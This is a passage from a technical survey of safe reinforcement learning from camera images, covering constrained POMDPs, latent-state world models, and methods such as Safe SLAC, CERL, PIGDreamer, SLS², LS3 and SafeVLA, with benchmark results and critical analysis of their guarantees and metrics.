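A *constrained partially observable Markov decision process* describes this problem. It adds to the CMDP a set of possible observations and the probability O(o | s) of receiving observation o in state s. Rewards and costs still depend on the true state, and the budget still limits the expected total cost. But the agent can choose actions based only on its past observations and actions.

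The agent can summarise that history in a belief, which here assigns a probability to each state the robot might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all previous states s predicts where the robot could be after its action. The factor O(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states that make the new image likely. The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

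Suppose two aisles look alike, but one ends at a staircase, and the robot assigns equal probability to being in each. A yellow sign appears in 90% of images from the safe aisle and 20% of images from the other. Seeing the sign once lowers the probability of a staircase from 50% to 18%, and seeing it again lowers it to about 5%, if the two images are independent. Successive frames are rarely independent, because a sign that misleads the robot in one frame will still be there in the next. The robot may have to drive to a different viewpoint before it can tell the aisles apart, which takes time and earns no reward.

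Exact beliefs are impractical to compute from camera images, so most methods approximate them with a *latent state*, a short vector of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing one or more images. The network updates the vector after each action and image, so the vector can retain the position of a bucket that has left the frame.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, argue that agents without access to the true state underestimate future risk. They prove that an agent's optimal value is at least as high when it knows the state as when it knows only its history, and they apply this result to cost as well as reward. But the optimal value in their proof comes from the actions that maximize the total, which for cost are the most harmful actions.

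Suppose turning left is harmful in one of two identical-looking aisles, and turning right is harmful in the other. An agent that knows which aisle it is in could do harm every time, while one that doesn't know would do harm half the time whichever way it turned. The second agent's value of 0.5 is lower than 1, but it is the correct expected cost, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent underestimates its risk. Image-based critics may still underestimate risk in practice, for example through the bias that Gao and colleagues measured.

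### Hazards too small to learn

Many world models learn their latent state by reconstructing images. An encoder compresses the image into a latent state, a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from that state, and training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images. This works well for large features such as walls, but the latent state can omit a small hazard.

A hazard of 3 by 3 pixels covers 0.2% of a 64-by-64 image. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the hazard is 0.5 darker than the floor, and the decoder reconstructs the hazard as floor. The mean squared error rises by 9 × 0.25 / 4,096, or about 0.0005. Making the whole image too bright by 6 levels out of 255 adds about the same amount. For an encoder with limited space, correcting that small brightness error therefore reduces the mean squared error as much as keeping the hazard.

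A hazard that covers 3 by 3 pixels at a distance of 4 metres covers about 12 by 12 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, at 1 metre. The encoder is more likely to represent the hazard at the closer distance, but a robot moving towards it at 1 metre per second then has only a second to react.

Training the latent state to predict reward doesn't solve this. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but require different actions to stay safe. For example, an aisle with a bucket in it and one without may both lead to the dock. Training the latent state to predict cost as well could help, but the agent then needs examples of cost, and harmful events may be rare.

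### Small miss rates add up

Suppose the encoder misses only 1% of hazards. If the robot passes 50 hazards in an episode and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The expected number of misses is 0.5, so if every miss leads to a collision, the policy's expected cost is five times a budget of 0.1. The encoder can miss at most 0.2% of hazards to stay within that budget. To establish this with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the encoder on about 1,500 independent hazards without a single miss.

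The encoder's misses usually share a cause, such as a black bucket on a dark floor. In the extreme case, it misses all 50 hazards in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. The chance of at least one miss falls to 1%, but the expected number of misses per episode is still 0.5, so the policy exceeds the budget by the same amount.

Successive frames are nearly identical, so an encoder that misses a hazard in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Seeing the hazard many times therefore helps less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, an encoder that missed a bucket in 40% of frames would miss it in ten successive frames only about once in 10,000 attempts.

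A world model's errors also build up when it predicts several steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Wang and colleagues add that a planner tends to select the actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the model wrongly predicts a clear path in one of 20 aisles, a planner that compares all 20 may well choose that aisle.

### Similar images can differ in danger

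Methods such as SNO-MDP certify a new state as safe because it is close to one already known to be safe. They rely on a Lipschitz constant L, the most that safety can change per unit of distance. A useful distance between images is hard to choose.

One way to measure the distance between two greyscale images is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. By this measure, adding the earlier 3-by-3-pixel hazard to a picture of clear floor changes the image by 1.5. Dimming the lights enough to lower every pixel by 0.05 changes it by 3.2, although the danger is the same.

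Suppose the clear image has a safety value of 0.5, the image with the hazard has −0.5, and the threshold for safety is zero. L must then be at least 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Even if the agent knows the clear image's value exactly, it can certify as safe only images within a distance of 0.5/0.67, or 0.75, so it cannot certify the same spot in slightly dimmer light. If the designer chooses a smaller L so that the safe set can grow, the agent may certify images that contain the hazard.

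The bucket behind the robot is an even harder case because the image is the same with or without it. The distance between the two images is zero but the danger differs, so no value of L is large enough. A latent state can help by including memory and by placing safe and unsafe situations far apart, as Doan and colleagues trained theirs to do. But the safety guarantee then depends on distances that a neural network has learned from data.

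### CRAX: from numbers to pixels

*CRAX* tested constrained learning algorithms on the same tasks with state vectors and with images. Its eight tasks each have three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 settings. The last column of the table shows whether any algorithm learned a useful policy from images at the easiest level.

| Task | What the robot has to do | What incurs a cost | Learned from images |
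|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reach a series of goals | Touching or entering hazards | Yes |
| Point Push | Push a block to a goal | The robot, but not the block, touching or entering hazards | First-person camera only |
| Point Circle | Circle a fixed point | Leaving the arena or entering hazards | Yes |
| Humanoid Velocity | Run forward | Exceeding a speed limit | No |
| Humanoid Height | Move forward under a low ceiling | Rising above a set height | No |
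| Spider Lift | Walk on some of its six legs | Putting a restricted foot down | No |
| Walker Pathway | Walk along a path | Stepping in hazard zones or falling | No |
| Reacher Reach | Move a two-part arm to a target | Any part of the arm crossing a hazard | No |

#### Results from state vectors

The comparison covers seven methods that account for cost, plus ordinary PPO, which ignores it. Each run lasted 500 million steps, with ten random seeds and a cost budget of 25 per episode. For each method, the table counts the settings in which the final policy's average cost was below 25, and those in which it also earned the highest reward among policies that met this limit.

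| Method | How it treats cost | Within budget, of 24 | Best safe reward, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is over budget | 17 | 8 |
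| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update with a trust region | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between reward and cost | 14 | 3 |

No method was best on every task. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at meeting the budget but often gave up a lot of reward. On the hardest version of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 7, while P3O earned 56 with a cost of 23.5. P3O exceeded the budget seven times, but never by more than 4 units. Ordinary PPO had an average cost of 1,153 on the easiest version of Humanoid Velocity.

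Some methods met the budget without doing the task. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, the spider is allowed to put down only two of its six feet. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, FOCOPS and CRPO all stayed within the budget there, but their rewards rounded to 0.0.

PPO-Sauté did poorly partly because the right penalty for exceeding the budget is hard to find. On Point Goal, a penalty of 1 left its cost at 94. A penalty of 20 cut the cost to 12 but made the reward negative.

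CRAX also measured violations during training for four of the methods at the easiest level, counting only the cost above the budget and averaging it over each run. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's average excess was larger than the whole budget, although its final policy had a cost of only 19. On Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods clearly exceeded the budget during training. So these algorithms often broke the constraint while learning, even when they received the state as numbers.

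#### Results from cameras

For the image experiments, CRAX trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level of each task. The agent received a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels from a camera either on the robot or outside it. CRAX shifted the training images slightly at random so that the network would not depend on exact pixel positions.

On Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, every method earned less reward with the first-person camera than with state vectors, and even less with the external camera. Results also varied more between runs, and the constrained methods stayed within the budget less reliably, especially with the external camera. CRAX plots these results without listing the values, so it is hard to say exactly how much reward fell.

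On the other five tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images. Even ordinary PPO failed, and it has no safety constraint, so the constraint cannot be the only reason for the failures. At least part of the difficulty is extracting the state from the image.

The external camera worked worse than the first-person camera, even though it can show hazards behind the robot. This suggests that a limited field of view was not the main problem on these three tasks. The external camera may have done worse because the robot and the hazards look smaller from outside.

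The set-up was also unfavourable to images. A single still frame does not show speed, so the agent in Humanoid Velocity could not see whether it was over the speed limit, whereas the state vectors include joint velocities. The learning settings also affect reward. With state vectors, a smaller limit on each PPO update raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push from 25 to 81. CRAX tuned these settings on state vectors, so image-based agents might do better with settings tuned on images.

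None of the methods tested in CRAX had a world model. CRAX therefore provides strong evidence that adding a cost term to a simple image-based policy is not enough, but little evidence about agents that build up a latent state from many frames. Such agents have produced most of the progress on safe learning from images.

### A safety critic on a latent state

An early example is Safe SLAC, which Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, built from an existing image-based method called SLAC. It works as follows:

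1. The robot takes random actions for 60,000 steps, and the program stores the images, rewards and costs.
2. A world model learns to compress each image and what came before it into a latent state of 232 numbers. It has to predict the next image, the reward and whether there will be a cost.
3. A safety critic learns to predict the total future cost from the latent state and an action. A second critic does the same for reward.
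4. Primal-dual updates adjust the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ.

Steps 2 to 4 then continue as new data arrive. Predicting cost in step 2 helps the encoder keep information about small hazards that reconstruction alone might drop.

The program adjusts λ using the cost that the robot actually incurred. Hogewind and colleagues first tried the safety critic's predictions, as earlier methods had done, but these were so biased that the agent did not learn safe policies. Any image-based method that relies on a learned critic to decide when the robot is within its budget could have the same problem.

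Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on six Safety Gym tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and three random seeds per task. Its final policy was safe on five tasks, and its rewards were competitive with those of LAMBDA, an earlier method that learns world models. On the sixth task, where the four-legged Doggo must reach a goal, the final cost was slightly over budget. Tripling the step size for λ made Doggo much safer but lowered its reward.

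In Point Push, Safe SLAC's agent stayed safe but made little progress at pushing the box to the goal. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to the box, which hides the surroundings while the robot pushes it, so the robot has to rely on memory. Methods with direct sensor readings earned much more reward. Safe SLAC was also trained on sequences of only ten images, which did little to train the network to remember a hazard for longer than that.

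Safe SLAC can learn a safe final policy from images, but it doesn't keep the robot safe while learning. It begins with random actions, and λ rises only after the robot has incurred too much cost.

### Planning for the worst world model

CERL, a forerunner of ActSafe, aims to stay within the budget during training as well. The method, described in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024), trains an ensemble of world models on the same images. Every model predicts an expected cost for each policy, and CERL uses the highest one.

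Suppose five models predict costs of 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29 for a policy that drives between two rows of hazards. The average is 18.8, which is within a budget of 25, but CERL uses the highest prediction, 29, and treats the policy as unsafe. Like ActSafe, CERL uses a log-barrier method to keep each update within the budget.

As and colleagues compared CERL with CPO and LAMBDA on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles. They used a budget of 25, five random seeds and 5 million training steps. CERL was the only method that stayed within the budget throughout training. The other two took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to come within it. CERL's final reward was similar to LAMBDA's, though slightly lower on the goal-reaching task, and both were higher than CPO's.

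LAMBDA also learns from images with a world model, so a latent state alone doesn't explain CERL's safety. As and colleagues credit the log-barrier method with much of the improvement. Their later image experiments with ActSafe support this, since the agent exceeded its budget when they replaced the log barrier.

The safety guarantee requires the true environment to be among the models under consideration, a safe starting policy and smooth dynamics. According to As and colleagues, these conditions are hard to satisfy realistically, so a general guarantee is practically impossible. All the models can also make the same mistake, as with SOOPER's ensemble. If none of them represents a small hazard, even the highest predicted cost will be too low.

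### Extra information during training

A simulator tracks the exact position of every hazard, even when the robot's camera doesn't show it. PIGDreamer, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses this *privileged information* during training and only images afterwards. It can include the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, and the robot's speed and orientation.

PIGDreamer trains two world models side by side. One learns from images, and the other learns from the privileged information. It then uses the extra information in three places:

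- **The latent state.** A third network sees both the image and the privileged information. Training pulls the latent state of the image model towards this network's output, so the image model learns to infer hazards and speeds from what the camera has shown.
- **The reward and cost predictors.** These also use privileged information, so they don't have to guess whether a hidden hazard caused a cost.
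- **The critics.** They judge the policy's actions with knowledge of the true state.

The policy uses only the latent state from images. During training, the two world models simulate the same 15 steps in parallel, and an augmented Lagrangian term penalizes exceeding the budget. After training, the designer keeps only the image model and the policy.

A simpler approach is to train a teacher with full information and have an image-based student copy it. But the teacher may reverse the robot because its information shows no bucket behind it, and a student that copies this will also reverse when there is one. When Huang and colleagues tried this on Point Push, the average cost was 12.4, compared with 1.2 for PIGDreamer.

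On three harder tasks from GUARD, PIGDreamer's average reward was 10.7, compared with 4.5 for SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information. Their average costs were 4.6 and 4.2, respectively. PIGDreamer took 28% longer to train because of its second world model. The gain in reward varied by task. On one task with a four-legged robot, the reward rose from 2.5 to 14.2, but a humanoid earned only 2.1 and had a cost of 10.6.

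The results on Safety-Gymnasium are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues report different costs for PIGDreamer in two tables of the same paper. They set a budget of 2 per episode. In one table, PIGDreamer exceeds it on three of four tasks, with costs of 4.2 on Car Goal, 12.5 on Point Button and 6.8 on Racecar Goal. In the other, the costs for those tasks are 0.9, 2.0 and 1.2, which are within the budget. Both tables show costs well below the usual budget of 25.

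Huang and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Without the training that aligns the latent state, privileged information improved the results only slightly, even though the critics and predictors still had it. Most of the benefit therefore came from a better latent state. The CRAX results also suggest that reading the image is a large part of the problem.

PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer on Point Button, a task with moving obstacles. An agent that received the privileged information directly did no better either, so missing information probably did not limit performance on that task.

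A designer can use PIGDreamer only where such information is available, usually in a simulator, and the method has no guarantee for a real robot whose floor or lighting differs from the simulator's. Wendl and colleagues similarly relied on a simulator to train SOOPER's encoder for the image-based cart-pole test before safe exploration began.

### Error bounds for plans in latent space

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLS², which plans in a latent space, as LS3 does, but also calculates how wrong its predictions could be. SLS² learns from a fixed set of recorded images and actions and does not explore.

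An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, 12 for a task with a rope. The latent state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image, which gives the model information about motion. A second network predicts the next latent state. It trains on predictions five steps ahead, so it learns to limit the build-up of errors. In a test with a two-jointed arm and no safety constraint, the planner reached its goal in 83.5% of trials, compared with 24.5% when the network had trained on single-step predictions.

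#### From past errors to a bound

SLS² uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose the program sorts 999 recorded prediction errors from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 990th error is at most 1%. The bound holds however complicated the neural network is.

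The errors must be *exchangeable*, meaning that if the new error were shuffled in with the old ones, no one could tell from their order which was new. For a ten-step plan with a bound of this kind at each step, the chance that at least one error exceeds its bound is at most 10%.

The planner then works in three steps:

1. It plans a sequence of actions towards the goal, together with corrections the robot will make if it strays from the path.
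2. It calculates a *tube* around the path, which contains every latent state the robot could reach if each error stays within its bound.
3. It accepts the plan only if the whole tube lies in a region that a learned classifier labels safe, and that resembles the recorded data.

The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

#### What the theorem covers

Nath and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps of a plan. The theorem has three assumptions:

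- The errors that occur while the robot follows the plan are exchangeable with the recorded ones.
- The error bounds in the plan are large enough for the states the robot actually visits.
- The corrections keep the robot in the tube for any errors within those bounds. The planner calculates them from a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, and the theorem doesn't account for the error in that approximation.

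The guarantee concerns latent states, so whether the physical robot avoids harm also depends on the classifier. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier's threshold with images of unsafe situations so that it recognises a new unsafe image with a chosen probability, again assuming exchangeability. But this probability is an average over unsafe images like those in the calibration set. A planner searches for routes that the classifier labels safe, so it may find unsafe routes that the classifier has mislabelled.

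The theorem also covers only one plan at a time. The plans in the safety tests were five or ten steps long, while the recorded rope episodes averaged about 80 steps. Bounding the risk over a whole episode would require a further argument.

The calibration data came from the recorded expert episodes that Nath and colleagues used to train the models. Their main text describes this data as held out from training. If the network had trained on the same transitions, its errors on them would be smaller than on new ones, and the bounds would be too tight.

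Nath and colleagues set the permitted error level to 0.4 for the rope task and 0.1 for the other two tasks. If that level is the value of δ for a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube on the rope task.

#### Results

Nath and colleagues ran 35 simulated trials of SLS² on each of three tasks. The table compares SLS² with the same planner without the tubes. "Safe" means the robot stayed within the limit throughout a trial.

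| Task and limit | Without tubes, safe | SLS², safe | SLS², safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm: avoid a range of joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 31% | 94% | 94% |
| Two arms moving a rope: clear a bump on the table | 69% | 100% | 89% |

The tubes made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks. Another method, which used a learned critic to veto unsafe actions in the same kind of latent space, was safe in every trial with the two-jointed arm but in only 37% of the rope trials and none of the cube trials. SLS² was safe in all 35 rope trials, which is far better than its guarantee requires, though that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

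Nath and colleagues also ran the rope task on two real robot arms, but with the ordinary planner and no safety constraint, so the safety results come only from simulation. The classifier needed labelled images of safe and unsafe situations, which are easy to produce in a simulator but harder to obtain for a real storeroom.

Exploration would strain the exchangeability assumption. Suppose the recorded data come from the middle of the storeroom, and the robot is about to explore a dim aisle it has never entered. Its prediction errors there may be much larger than the recorded ones, so the bounds no longer hold. SLS² requires plans to stay in a region that resembles the data, which would tend to keep the robot out. To explore the aisle safely, the robot would have to expand that region gradually and recalibrate its bounds as it went, which SLS² does not do.

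## Learning from sparse rewards and images together

A robot that relies on a camera often has a sparse reward as well, and each difficulty makes the other worse. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LS3* that images often don't expose the features a designer would need to reward partial progress. To reward the storeroom robot for each centimetre it moves closer to the dock, the program needs the distance to the dock, which a camera doesn't supply.

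### How the difficulties compound

An encoder learns from the images the agent has collected. Merckling, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Exploratory State Representation Learning*, note that a good compressed state requires varied experience, which is hard to collect if the environment gives no reward at first. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (2021) calls this a chicken and egg problem, because exploring well also requires a good compressed state. In both papers, the agent explores for the sake of exploring while the encoder learns, and neither paper limits the harm the agent can do.

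A safety limit rules out that solution. Suppose the storeroom robot has driven only in the well-lit middle of the room, so its encoder works well there but badly in the four dim aisles leading out of it. If the agent detects its own uncertainty, it stays out of the aisles and never collects the images that would improve the encoder there. If it doesn't, it may drive into a bucket that is missing from the encoder's output. The reward is zero everywhere the robot has been, so the agent also can't tell which aisle would be worth improving the encoder for.

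Errors from a poor image encoder slow learning much more when rewards are sparse. Suppose the earlier robot, which must make 20 correct choices in a row, has an encoder that causes its safety filter to reject the correct move 20% of the time. With feedback after every choice, the robot can try again, and a correct move takes 1.25 attempts on average. With a reward only at the end, all 20 correct moves have to pass the filter in one episode, which happens about 1.2% of the time, so a search that took a million episodes without these errors takes 87 million. If the encoder's error blocks the correct move at the same junction every time, the robot never reaches the reward.

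Every method that has made progress on learning from sparse rewards and images together has relied on something obtained outside safe exploration. ActSafe, for example, used an unrestricted warm-up before its image-based tasks with sparse rewards, and SOOPER used an encoder and a backup policy from a simulator.

### LS3: staying close to past successes

Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3, 2021) is still the clearest attempt to learn safely from sparse rewards and images together, although later methods have better world models. Its safe set consists of the states from which the robot has already completed the task. From any of these states, the robot can avoid harm by repeating what worked before.

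The robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, so the return shows only how long it took. Before it starts, it has recordings of both success and failure:

| Task | What the robot has to do | Successful demonstrations | Other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Move a point around an obstacle to a goal | 50 | 50 with harm |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a two-jointed arm around a forbidden zone | 50 | 50 with harm, 100 short random ones |
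| Sequential pushing | Push three blocks forward without pushing them off the table | 500 | 300 random or harmful |
| Cable routing, on a real robot | Guide the end of a cable to a goal without touching an obstacle | 420 | 150 random |

The demonstrations are safe but clumsy. In the navigation task, a script moves the point north for 20 steps and east for 40 before it turns towards the goal. Another script steers straight at the obstacle to produce examples of harm. The robot then practises for about 250 episodes in simulation. On the pushing task, it starts with more than three times that many recorded episodes.

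From these recordings LS3 trains six parts:

- an encoder that compresses each 64-by-64 colour image into 32 numbers
- a world model, made of several networks, that predicts the next latent state
- a goal classifier, which recognises latent states where the task is complete
- a harm classifier, which estimates the probability that a latent state is a forbidden one
- a value function, which predicts the return from states where the goal is still out of reach
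- a safe-set classifier, which estimates how likely a latent state is to belong to the safe set

The program updates all of these except the encoder after every ten episodes in simulation, or every five on the real robot. The encoder trains only once, on the recordings. LS3 avoids the chicken and egg problem because the encoder doesn't depend on cautious exploration for its data. But the encoder also doesn't improve when the robot reaches a place that the recordings don't show.

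#### The safe-set classifier

A simple classifier would treat every state from a successful episode as a positive example and every other state as a negative one. But suppose the robot drives well for 40 steps and then misses the dock. All 40 steps would count as negative, even though successful episodes pass through the same places. LS3 therefore trains the classifier f towards

max(1_S(s_t), γ_S f(s_{t+1}))

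Here 1_S is 1 for a state from a successful episode and 0 otherwise, and γ_S is a discount between 0 and 1. If 1_S is 0, γ_S is 0.9 and the next state scores 0.9, the current state's target is 0.81 instead of 0. The recursion therefore gives some credit to states that lead into the safe set. Without it, LS3 did about as well on navigation but learned more slowly on Reacher and did much worse on pushing.

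#### Planning back to the safe set

At each step, LS3 chooses an action as follows:

1. It compresses the current image and draws 1,000 random sequences of three or five actions.
2. It simulates each sequence 20 times in the world model.
3. It gives a very low score to any sequence that has more than a 20% estimated chance of harm at some step, or that ends outside the safe set.
4. It scores the others by whether they reach the goal and by the value of their last state.
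5. It draws new sequences similar to the best 100, and repeats this for five rounds in all.

The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

Only the end of a plan has to be in the safe set, which gives the robot some freedom to explore. With five-step plans, it can cut a corner by leaving the known route for four steps, as long as the fifth brings it back. If the shortcut works, its states join the safe set. Because the robot replans at every step, it doesn't have to return, so the set can grow outwards.

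The same rule also deals with the sparse reward, since the robot searches near routes that are known to reach the goal. However, it is unlikely to find a route far from its demonstrations. On the pushing task, long plans took the robot too far from the safe set and made it unreliable, while one-step plans kept it from improving much.

LS3 does not guarantee safety, because it learns both classifiers from data. It also relaxes the requirement that a plan end in the safe set when no plan meets it, lowering the required score by a fifth and searching again.

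### What LS3 achieved

Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with a version of LS3 without the safe-set rule and with three other methods that used all or part of the same recordings. SACfD imitates the demonstrations, then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for harm. SACfD+RRL adds a recovery policy that takes over when a safety critic predicts danger. AWAC learns a policy from all the recordings before it starts to practise.

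The paper calls an episode a "violation" if the robot enters a forbidden state, so violations here are harmful events. The table covers every training episode across ten random seeds. Each pair of percentages gives the success rate and then the violation rate, followed by the number of violations per success.

| Method | Reacher | Per success | Pushing | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACfD | 50.2%, 14.6% | 0.29 | 42.5%, 3.3% | 0.08 |
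| SACfD+RRL | 47.3%, 14.2% | 0.30 | 46.6%, 5.4% | 0.12 |
| AWAC | 25.5%, 39.8% | 1.56 | 0.6%, 13.8% | 23 |
| LS3 without safe set | 73.6%, 24.7% | 0.34 | 36.6%, 12.2% | 0.33 |
| LS3 | 87.0%, 10.2% | 0.12 | 64.8%, 10.7% | 0.17 |

On the navigation task, LS3 succeeded in 98.8% of episodes and violated constraints in 0.5%, a ratio of 0.005 violations per success. The ratio was 0.02 for LS3 without the safe set and 0.33 for AWAC. SACfD violated constraints slightly more often than LS3 and succeeded less often, so its ratio was also higher. SACfD+RRL had the lowest violation rate, 0.1%.

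The safe set clearly helps. Removing it lowered the success rate and raised the violation rate on all three tasks.

The physical experiment used a surgical robot and three random seeds. LS3 soon routed the cable faster than its demonstrations did. SACfD and SACfD+RRL never learned the task and violated the constraints more often than LS3. Wilcox and colleagues plot the rates without listing them. All the methods also received a mask that picked out the cable in the image, which made learning from pixels easier.

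### Do weaker learners only look safer?

On the pushing task, LS3 succeeded about one and a half times as often as SACfD but violated constraints more than three times as often. The gap in violation rates is too large to be chance, since the standard errors are 1.6 percentage points for LS3 and 0.3 for SACfD. Wilcox and colleagues explain that SACfD has fewer violations because it fails at the task more often and so spends less time near danger.

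This is plausible, because a robot that never touches a block can't push one off the table. But it doesn't account for the whole gap. In the simulator a violation freezes the robot, so an episode that violates before reaching the goal can't go on to succeed. SACfD therefore either succeeded or violated in about 46% of its pushing episodes, and it must have pushed blocks in all of those. Suppose it stayed away from the blocks in every other episode, while LS3 pushed them in every single one. This is the assumption most favourable to LS3. SACfD's violation rate is then 7.2% of the episodes in which it pushed blocks, and LS3's is still 10.7%. (Counting episodes ignores how long the robot spends near the edge in each one, which might explain some of the rest.)

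The other methods don't fit the explanation well either. On the pushing task, LS3 without the safe set succeeded less often than SACfD and violated constraints almost four times as often. AWAC almost never succeeded and had the highest violation rate. On Reacher, SACfD succeeded less often and violated constraints more often than LS3.

Part of LS3's harm probably comes from its planner's risk threshold, which allows up to a 20% estimated chance of harm at each step. In a separate test on the pushing task, lower thresholds generally led to fewer violations.

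### Why harm and success belong in the same report

Violation and success rates should be read together, because a robot can avoid violations by doing nothing, or complete its task but knock things over on the way. Dividing the violation rate by the success rate gives the number of violations per success. At the rates above, LS3 would commit about 165 violations per 1,000 successes on the pushing task, and SACfD about 78. On Reacher, the figures are about 117 for LS3 and 291 for SACfD.

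The ratio can't replace the budget, though. If a designer allows one violation in 20 episodes, SACfD is acceptable on the pushing task and LS3 isn't, and LS3 wouldn't be even if it succeeded every time.

The same issue affects newer robots. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs movements for a robot. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated episodes from 24 VLA policies for excessive force, disturbed objects, tilted cups and similar faults. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes broke at least one safety rule.

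The share of episodes that are successful but unsafe can be misleading on its own. Of the nine policies tested in the kitchen, π₀ had the lowest share, 12.3%, but mostly because it completed only 32.4% of its tasks. Across all its episodes, 56% were unsafe.

Fan and colleagues also found that 58% of failed episodes broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. Failed episodes can therefore be less safe than successful ones, the opposite of what Wilcox and colleagues suggest happened in the pushing task. The pattern depends on whether the robot fails by staying away or by moving clumsily.

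The simulator's collision rules also affect how well agents perform. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested six agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. When the simulator let them slide along obstacles, 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful episodes included a collision. When obstacles stopped them instead, their success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

A useful report gives the success rate, the share of all episodes with harm, and the share of all episodes that succeeded without harm. For safe exploration, it also needs the total harm during training.

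### Starting from a policy that already works

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) offer a way around the combined difficulty of sparse rewards and image observations. They start with an encoder trained on large collections of images and text, and they learn basic skills from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then begins with a policy that interprets images reasonably well and sometimes succeeds. Most of this training still takes place in simulation because trials on a real robot are expensive and, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes, unsafe ones have physical consequences.

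*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the CMDP to a VLA. A simulated household robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. It incurred a cost for getting stuck in corners, hitting things it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile objects, knocking down precariously placed ones, or touching dangerous equipment. The researchers trained the policy with a Lagrange multiplier for 15 to 25 million steps. They set the cost budget at 20% of the cost incurred by FLaRe, a similar method that ignores safety. The table shows success rate, then average cost per episode.

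| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues also measured harm when the robot fails, by giving it almost impossible tasks with unfamiliar goals and instructions. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7, mostly from repeated collisions, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. SafeVLA tended to look around cautiously for a while and then stop.

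Training with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without these hazards raised the safety cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered the success rate to 64.5%. SafeVLA therefore relies on a simulator, where meeting these hazards does no damage. Zhang and colleagues later ran a trained policy on a real robot and report that it avoided obstacles, but they give no success or collision rates.

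*VLA-Stem* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to make the sparse reward denser. It trains an additional policy with rewards for success, grasping the object and staying close to the motion the VLA proposes, and a penalty for collisions. The agent gets feedback long before it completes the task. Training introduces fixed obstacles first and moving ones later. The collision penalty has a preset weight at each stage, so it isn't a constraint in the CMDP sense.

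### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) moves the practice from the simulator to a world model that generates video. The world model has 14 billion parameters and is built on Wan 2.2, an existing video generator. It takes recent frames and the robot's next eight actions, and generates the eight frames that should follow. The VLA then chooses its next actions based on the generated frames, and the cycle repeats for up to 240 steps on most tasks.

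The safety signal comes from a small network called the safety head. It takes the world model's current latent state and the eight proposed actions, and predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps. The cost of an imagined episode is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. If the robot has a 90% chance of contact at 16 steps out of 240 and none at the others, the average over all the steps is 0.06, well below the budget of 0.2, but the average over the worst 16 is 0.9.

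The reward comes from an image classifier that predicts whether the task is complete in each generated frame. The program averages these predictions over the episode, so finishing the task halfway through earns about 0.5 and never finishing earns close to zero. *SafeDojo* describes this reward as dense, but the training labels mark only completed tasks, so the reward contains little information about partial progress.

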